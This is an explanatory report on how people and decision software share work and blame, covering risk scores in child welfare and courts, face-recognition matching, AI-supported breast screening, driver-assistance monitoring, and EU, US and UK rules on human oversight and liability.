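*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) contrasts child welfare with courts, where some studies found that judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions and found that officers sometimes altered a risk score by changing how they filled in the form. One officer in Virginia counted informal work as employment because he thought the question was really about how people spent their time. He may have been right, but a judge who saw only the final score wouldn't know he had made that choice.

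### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a trial involving 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care.

Children whose cases were reviewed with the tool available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams seem to have chosen better which children to investigate among those with similar scores. They didn't carry out more investigations overall, or investigate more children with high scores. When they had the tool, their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what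 had changed. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

The tool's designers had deliberately left the current allegation out of its data, so the teams always had important information that the software lacked. This may be why the combination worked.

The trial is strong evidence that staff did better with the tool than without it, though the current analysis leaves out 544 children whose cases went to overflow teams that didn't use the tool. The evidence that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have alone is much weaker. No group of children had their cases decided by software alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the software. Staff with the tool did slightly better than this simulation, but the difference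 could easily be due to chance.

Staff elsewhere in Colorado seldom let a similar tool change their minds. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, where some teams could see a score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores, but tended to dismiss mid-range ones and those that conflicted with their own view. They said, for example, that the tool relied too much on a family's past. Although staff didn't object to the tool in principle, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. When staff use a tool this way, its scores will rarely mislead them or correct their mistakes.

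## Which ways of dividing the work have been shown to help?

The same person and the same software can make more or fewer mistakes depending on who answers first and which cases each handles. Researchers have tested several arrangements, mostly in laboratory and online experiments. The largest field test was in breast screening, and there is hardly any field evidence from courts or police work.

### Averaging separate judgements

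One option is to have a person and a machine judge the same case separately, then average their answers. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested this with 184 people and 20 very difficult pairs of photographs. The participants included 87 trained face examiners and reviewers, 13 super-recognisers with exceptional natural ability, and control groups of fingerprint examiners and students. They rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that each pair showed the same person.

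In a laboratory test, one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than either alone, and than two examiners combined. NIST noted that examiners didn't combine their judgements with software in real cases.

Averaging helps because separate mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose the machine's scores are typically off by an amount s (the standard deviation of its errors), the person's ratings are off by k times as much, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average's error is

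s² × (1 + k² + 2rk) / 4

The average is more accurate than the machine alone only if this is less than s², which simplifies to

k² + 2rk < 3

If the errors are unrelated, averaging the person's and the machine's estimates helps as long as the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the machine's. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.3. If the errors are perfectly correlated, a less accurate person can't help. Someone who sees the machine's answer first will probably repeat more of its mistakes, which raises the correlation and makes averaging less useful.

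Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found the same pattern in data from two face-matching tests. The figures below are AUCs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | 73 people, 84 pairs | 184 people, 20 pairs (the 2018 data) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Machine averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Machine averaged only with people close to it in accuracy, and used alone otherwise | 0.969 | 0.975 |

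In the first test, people with an AUC as low as 0.855, noticeably worse than the machine's, could still improve its answers. But 18 of the 73 pairings did worse than the machine alone. In the second test, averaging the machine's answers with everyone's made the results worse on average.

The reported gains from choosing people carefully are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the cut-off and measured the results on the same photographs. They also gave the person and the machine equal weight in every case, and a weighted average might have made use of weaker participants. The algorithms date from 2015 and 2017, and today's make far fewer mistakes, so fewer people are likely to be close enough in accuracy to help.

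Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared examiners and neural networks on 20 pairs of photographs from an international proficiency test for forensic scientists. Examiners had an average AUC of 0.91 and neural networks 0.88, while small groups that combined human experts with networks reached 0.92 to 0.99. Among the pairs showing different people, those that humans judged most alike tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks. Carragher and Hancock had found the opposite, that the same pairs are hard for both people and software. Only seven of the 20 pairs showed different people, too few to establish which pattern is typical.

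None of these studies used candidates from a police search. A search picks a face because it has a high score, so the same score is weak additional evidence that the match is right. Towler and colleagues suggest that an examiner compare the faces independently and that a second network then check the result.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A person can also record a judgement before seeing the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in an online simulation of a court. They asked 150 people to read testimony about three defendants and rate each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave the right answer for two defendants and the wrong one for the third.

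The AI's answer for the third defendant was wrong. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. Those who had judged first were then shown the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own. After that, 43% of them were right, not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the AI's answer from the start. Few of those who had judged first adopted the AI's verdict, but another 43% settled on "medium", which counted as an error.

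A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Judging first made people's initial answers more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the advantage disappeared once they saw its answer. Judging first may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's correct answers before judging were more accurate, but there was no significant difference in the second.

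Agudo and colleagues describe a more favourable result from a 2019 experiment, in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested. People who made a prediction, saw the risk score and then predicted again were more accurate than those who saw the score first or never saw it. Recording a first judgement sometimes helps, then, even if people can revise it. It's safer to keep the first answer on file and, as Agudo and colleagues propose, have someone else examine any disagreement with the machine.

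Breast clinics have tried something similar with real patients. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each X-ray without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, doctors discussed the case even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found this worked better than the usual two readings. The software could add cases to the discussion but couldn't remove ones a radiologist had flagged, so it was mainly a safeguard against missed cancers.

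### Passing on the hard cases

Having a person judge every case takes a lot of time. Instead, the machine can decide the cases it handles well and pass the others to a person. When software learns from past cases which ones to pass on, researchers call this learning to defer. Let m be the machine's chance of being right about a case, h the person's chance, and c the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The machine should refer the case if

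h − m > c

Suppose police need to compare 1,000 pairs of faces:

| Photographs | Comparisons | Machine right | Person right | Machine's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 99% | 94% | 8 | 48 |
| Blurred | 150 | 80% | 88% | 30 | 18 |
| Barely usable | 50 | 60% | 62% | 20 | 19 |

If preventing one error is worth 20 reviews, c is 0.05, and the machine should refer only the blurred photographs. That would leave 46 errors, compared with 58 for the machine alone and 85 for the person alone. The machine is least reliable on the barely usable photographs, but referring them would take 50 more reviews to prevent one error. Police would do better to stop using those photographs.

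This method fails when the machine reports high confidence in wrong answers. Suppose the police install a new camera and the machine's accuracy on clear photographs drops to 90%, but its reported confidence stays at 99%. It will make 80 errors on those photographs, and no reviewer will see any of them. Having people check a random sample of the high-confidence cases would reveal the problem.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found that most of a face-matching algorithm's mistakes had scores close to its threshold. Referring borderline cases to a person would therefore have caught many of these mistakes. But the researchers also note that even good algorithms sometimes match two people of different sexes. A person would probably notice such a mistake at once, but only if the system referred the case to them.

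### Breast screening in Sweden

The best field evidence for a version of selective referral comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in many countries two radiologists read every breast X-ray, although radiologists are scarce. For a randomly chosen half of the women in the trial, two radiologists read the X-rays without AI. For the other half, AI software scored each X-ray from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

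Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

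| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arrangement also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial mainly aimed to check that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the arrangement passed the test, but the trial didn't show that it reduced interval cancers.

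With AI, screening found a larger share of cancers, mostly because it detected more and only partly because it missed fewer. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so detecting more is not always a benefit. The position paper describes the extra detections as a real benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial doesn't support letting software clear X-rays alone, because at least one radiologist read every one. It also tested the referral rule and the help with detection together, so their effects can't be separated. In a later study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers. Under the trial's rule, just one radiologist would have read the X-rays for the other 55%.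 A newer version did no better on these cancers. Some may not have been visible at screening, so a second radiologist wouldn't necessarily have found them.

The police could copy this approach by sending risky face matches to two examiners and the others to one. They would need to set the rule using cases in which they later established who the person was. Screening programmes can gradually learn which cancers they missed, but the police may never find out that they rejected a correct match.

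### Prompts, explanations and practice

Software can also encourage people to think before they accept its answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several of these "cognitive forcing" measures in a 2021 experiment where participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a replacement. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. When the suggestion was wrong, people who decided first did better and followed it less often than people who saw it immediately. But they still followed some wrong suggestions, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Busy officials might therefore look for ways around such measures.

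Showing people how accurate or confident the software is seems to help less. Kokje and colleagues ran three online face-matching experiments using software that was right about 93% of the time. In the first, they told 94 people at different points that the software's accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. People did about equally well in all three conditions.

In the third experiment, 75 people saw the software's verdict on each pair of faces, and for half the pairs they also saw how similar it rated the faces. The similarity rating made them more certain of their answers and raised their accuracy by about one percentage point, but it helped only when the software was right. Participants as a group did no better than the software alone in any of the three experiments, though some individuals did. Most participants were students or paid volunteers with nothing at stake. The software made few mistakes,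 so the results for the pairs it got wrong are less precise.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that explanations didn't help much on average either. Kokje and colleagues cite research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust. An explanation is most likely to help if it points to something a person can check, such as a missed court date that the software counted twice.

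Practice can also backfire. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 face-matching experiment by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann in which people practised with software that was always right and received feedback on their own answers. Afterwards, they relied on the software more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Training that includes the software's typical failures might work better, but people would still have to recognise similar failures in new cases.

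### Keeping drivers involved

Carmakers can't ask a driver to record a judgement before the car acts, so they try to keep the driver watching the road. Unlike a sensor in the steering wheel, a camera can show where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has noticed a hazard.

For *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS tested 14 driver-assistance systems and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None met all the requirements for monitoring drivers. In the best-rated car, a Lexus, a test driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. The car began giving audible and visual warnings after four seconds and started an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds.

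At 65 mph, a car travels about 380 feet in four seconds, so even this system is better at ending long lapses than at preventing short ones. Uber's operator in Tempe looked down six seconds before the impact. A warning after four seconds would have left the operator only two seconds to look up, see Elaine Herzberg and react.

The tests measured how cars respond to inattention, not whether better monitoring prevents crashes. Reminders don't reliably restore attention. Drivers in the month-long Tesla study learned to stop them by nudging the wheel, though a camera should be harder to fool.

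Letting drivers share the steering might keep them more involved. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), 1,260 owners of cars with these systems watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. When passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The figure was 48% if the pickup had been weaving.

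Each group included one system that requires hands on the wheel and one that allows hands-free driving, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result. But people chose their own cars, and cautious drivers may prefer certain brands. The survey also measured what people said they would do and had no data on attention or crashes.

Carmakers can also block a system on roads it can't handle. This prevents the system from making mistakes there, without relying on the driver's attention. Whether it reduces crashes overall depends on what replaces the system. While Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, they can't enter freeway roadworks, but some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver instead, and others will take a slower route in a Waymo. Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect on crashes.

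### Costs and missing tests

The best-supported arrangements aren't equally practical everywhere. The table summarises what each would involve and how far researchers have tested it.

| Arrangement | Courts | Police face searches | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person judges first | Cheap, and might add a minute to a hearing; tested only in simulations | Practical for stored photographs; little time with live cameras; no field test | Too slow in an emergency; a remote assistant could do it while the car waits, but there is no public test |
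| Averaging | Easy to calculate, but the law expects the judge to decide; no court trial | Accurate in laboratories; no test in real cases | Too slow for a driver; averaging "steer left" and "steer right" could be dangerous |
| Selective referral | Could reserve longer hearings for uncertain cases; no court trial | Could reserve a second examiner for risky matches; no field test | Driverless cars already ask for help, but companies don't publish how well it works |
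| Prompts and confidence displays | Cheap; no test in a working court | Cheap; little benefit in laboratories | Warnings change drivers' behaviour; no clear evidence on crashes |

Courts could test independent judgement fairly easily. In a random half of cases, a judge could record a provisional ruling before seeing the score, and in the rest see the score first. Researchers could then check whether judges changed their rulings and how released defendants behaved. Needless detentions would still be hard to count, because no one can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but researchers could use the Dane County method to estimate how much their number changed.

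Careful face comparison would take police much more time. In Towler and colleagues' study, forensic examiners took an average of 8.7 hours to compare 20 pairs of faces, or about 26 minutes a pair. British police run more than 25,000 searches of the national database a month. If each search produced one candidate, comparing them at that pace would take about 10,800 hours a month, or full-time work for roughly 70 examiners.

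Super-recognisers took about three minutes per pair and were about as accurate as the examiners, so they could do the same work in under 1,400 hours. But nearly a third of their errors were highly confident claims that two different people were the same, an error the examiners never made. Police could have super-recognisers screen the candidates and send likely matches to examiners, as Towler and colleagues suggest, but that combination also needs testing. Detroit now requires evidence unrelated to the suspect's face before an arrest, and even an excellent comparison wouldn't replace that evidence.

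When a driverless car has already stopped safely, a second opinion might take only a few seconds. Two remote assistants could separately answer an open question, such as "what is the bus doing?", and the car could stay stopped if they disagreed. This would require more staff and could block traffic, especially if many cars needed help at once, as in San Francisco's power cut. If both assistants saw the same unclear video, they might make the same mistake.

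## Who is responsible when the decision is wrong?

Some decisions will be wrong however well an agency divides the work between people and software, and someone has to answer for them. Much of European law sets out in advance what a person overseeing the software must be able to do. The United States has fewer rules of that kind, so its courts usually work out who was at fault after someone has been jailed, injured or killed.

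### What the EU expects of an overseer

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that police and courts use. Companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely.

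The overseer must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions didn't prevent the bias. A company might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but a regulator could reply that nobody is effectively overseeing a system if its users keep accepting its mistakes.

The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, argues that people lack authority if a manager reviews their overrides as exceptions. By that standard, the hotline staff in Allegheny County would have lacked authority, because they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation the software had marked as mandatory.

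Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it. Both can work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator, according to a passage of the Act on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website.

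A second checker helps less if the same faces fool both checkers. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 40% of close lookalikes. If their mistakes were unrelated, 16% of the lookalikes would fool both. But if half the lookalikes fooled each checker 70% of the time and the other half only 10%, 25% would fool both.

The two-person rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore waive it for the searches most likely to end in an arrest. Another part of the Act would still stop police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a search of recorded images, but if one officer took a quick look at the result, the decision might no longer count as based "solely" on the search.

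These duties don't apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement. The EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle rules. The Act doesn't govern British police.

### When a score counts as the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.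 A separate directive sets similar limits for police and criminal courts, so Article 22 matters more for decisions about benefits and credit.

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weight given to each factor secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

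The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court didn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. It also didn't ban credit scores, and it left a German court to decide whether national law authorised this one.

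An official's agreement with a score is poor evidence that they relied on it, since judges in Dane County usually agreed with the Public Safety Assessment even when they hadn't seen it. The best way to show that an official draws strongly on a score would be to compare their decisions with similar ones made without it. It would be easier to prove that a written rule requires staff to refuse everyone who scores below a cut-off.

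In a February 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how a system used their data to reach its result. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that they were still being negotiated after the AI Act amendment became law.

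### A secret formula at sentencing

Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool with a secret formula, and lost. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing these ratings included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in choosing his sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the crime's seriousness, Loomis's history and the results of the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

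In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges can use COMPAS risk scores. Judges can consider a score, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

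According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, the court also required reports to warn judges that the COMPAS formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

These limits are hard to apply. If a judge rules out probation partly because of a score, and the alternative is prison, the score has contributed to the prison sentence. The court also only partly answered the objection about secrecy. Loomis could check 21 questions and answers in the report, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests, but not how much each one counted.

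The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but he couldn't know because he had already seen the score.

The Wisconsin court didn't decide whether COMPAS was accurate enough or racially fair, or whether judges could use it for bail. It allowed the tool to take gender into account because this improved accuracy, but Loomis had not argued that this violated his constitutional right to equal protection. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017, without endorsing or rejecting the ruling.

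### An arrest on a match alone

Police in Kentucky jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a false face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith decided it didn't protect Kilmer at this stage.

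Blame doesn't necessarily shift to the judge who signed the warrant. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Robert Dillon's lawyers make a similar complaint about the warrant request in Florida.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't establish that he did anything wrong. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and a jury may later reject them. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open how much corroboration police need. A rule against arrests based on a match alone might not have protected Dillon, because a witness had also picked him from a line-up.

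According to Osorio's lawsuit, Florence's own policy treated face matches only as leads. Breaking such a policy doesn't by itself make an officer liable. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023), a template for police forces in the state, says that breaking the policy can lead only to internal discipline. Suing a city is usually harder than suing an officer, because the plaintiff must show that the city's policies, customs or poor training caused the violation of their rights. In another wrongful arrest case, the liability of police in Reno, Nevada, depends on training, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

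People whom the police wrongly arrest can seek damages, and courts can also exclude evidence. In January 2025 an Ohio trial judge ruled for a murder suspect after police got a warrant to search his home without telling the issuing judge that facial recognition software had identified him, according to The Record. People can ask for either remedy only if they find out that police used facial recognition. Fan (2025), a legal scholar, proposes stricter standards for arrests based on such identifications, notice and disclosure before trial, and expert witnesses who can tell juries how the technology fails.

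### Dividing the blame for a crash

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had misled them about what it could do.

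In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and weren't part of the 67–33 split. That brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

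The verdict shows that a jury can hold the company that designed the system responsible even when the driver made an obvious mistake. But it doesn't establish that Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents, and another jury could divide the blame differently. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed, so the award could still change.

Britain has tried to settle more of these questions before a crash happens. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if the car can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Each authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives.

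| Type of car | Who answers for how it drives |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver |
| Authorised car with a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over when asked | The authorised company, until the user takes over or the time allowed for doing so runs out |
| Authorised car with no user-in-charge | The authorised company, with a licensed operator responsible for overseeing the journey |

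A user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for a driving offence that occurs while the car is driving itself, but remains responsible for things like insurance. They therefore don't have to notice every software error unprompted, which drivers often fail to do. They must still respond to a request to take over, and someone who has stopped watching the road may respond badly. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car misleadingly as self-driving.

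Under the Act, self-driving cars are meant to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but harder to check without a reliable crash rate for careful drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the Act's division of responsibility remains largely untested.

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. Most standards concern equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and none requires automated driving software to pass a driving test. A company can apply for an exemption to sell cars that don't meet a standard, normally up to 2,500 a year.

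The day after Tesla's Cybercab service began in September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the cars complied with federal rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). It did so because the cars lack the steering wheel, mirrors and brake pedals that cars normally need. The inquiry can't settle whether the Cybercab's software is safe, because a car could meet every equipment rule and still drive badly.

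NHTSA learns about software mainly after it is on the road, from complaints, investigations and companies' crash reports. The order requiring those crash reports also covers driver assistance if it was on within 30 seconds of certain serious crashes. The reports help NHTSA find defects that justify a recall, but they don't determine who was at fault. They also contain little information about remote staff, whose work Markey (2026) has asked the agency to investigate.

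### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what went wrong. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the crew had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

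The prosecution of Uber's test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, although Uber had removed the second operator and switched off the car's own emergency braking. But Vasquez had some control, since an attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Elish's argument better supports also investigating the company than excusing the operator.

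Elish's idea fits slower decisions less well. A detective who has months to check where a suspect was on the day of the crime has far more control than a pilot or driver with seconds to act. If he doesn't check, blaming him is reasonable, though his department may share the blame if it trained him poorly. In *Benavides*, the driver didn't bear all the blame either.

### Does a human overseer legitimise a bad tool?

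Ben Green, who ran several of the online experiments on risk scores, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the tool fails, the agency and the company that built it can blame that person.

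*Loomis* supports Green's concern about legitimacy. The court let judges use a tool that nobody had validated for Wisconsin, partly because it trusted them to weigh the score against other evidence. Many police forces similarly defend facial recognition by saying that a match is only a lead, although people are poor at telling lookalikes apart.

But Green's claim about what people can do is too general. Staff in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and children in Colorado had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when social workers could see a score. In both places, staff had important information that the software lacked. An agency should therefore have to show that its own overseers can catch its tool's mistakes, which is close to what Green recommends.

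Supporters of human oversight also argue that, even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate, a named person gives people someone to appeal to, can exercise discretion and can answer for the decision. In a review of oversight under the AI Act, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) identify accountability as one of the main claims linking human oversight to fairness.

An appeal is useful only if people know about the decision in time to contest it. In Michigan, some claimants learned of fraud accusations only after the deadline to appeal had passed. Having a person approve the accusations first would have given claimants someone to hold responsible, but no more time to appeal. A letter that reached them could have helped. An appeal also doesn't require a human to make the first decision. Software could approve routine benefit claims, for example, as long as a person with access to the full file reconsiders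 any refusal the claimant contests.

Discretion is a better reason to keep a judge at sentencing than to keep an examiner in a face search. A judge may reasonably show mercy to a young defendant, but mercy has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same person. Even at sentencing, discretion has drawbacks, as the racial differences in Virginia suggest.

Accountability can also be weaker than it sounds. American judges are generally immune from damages for their rulings, so a person jailed needlessly may be able to appeal but usually can't sue the judge. A human overseer may be easier to hold responsible under the EU's AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that, if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter. That could expose a careless overseer, but it could also draw attention away from a company that wrote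 unrealistic instructions.

Naming a person as responsible for the decision is therefore worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy, provided that person has the time, information and power to change the decision. But having a named person is a poor reason to excuse whoever chose the tool and set its threshold. Green proposes that before agencies use a tool, they publish evidence that it and its human oversight work, and get democratic approval. In Wisconsin, that would have meant testing COMPAS on local defendants before using it, instead of warning judges that nobody had done so.
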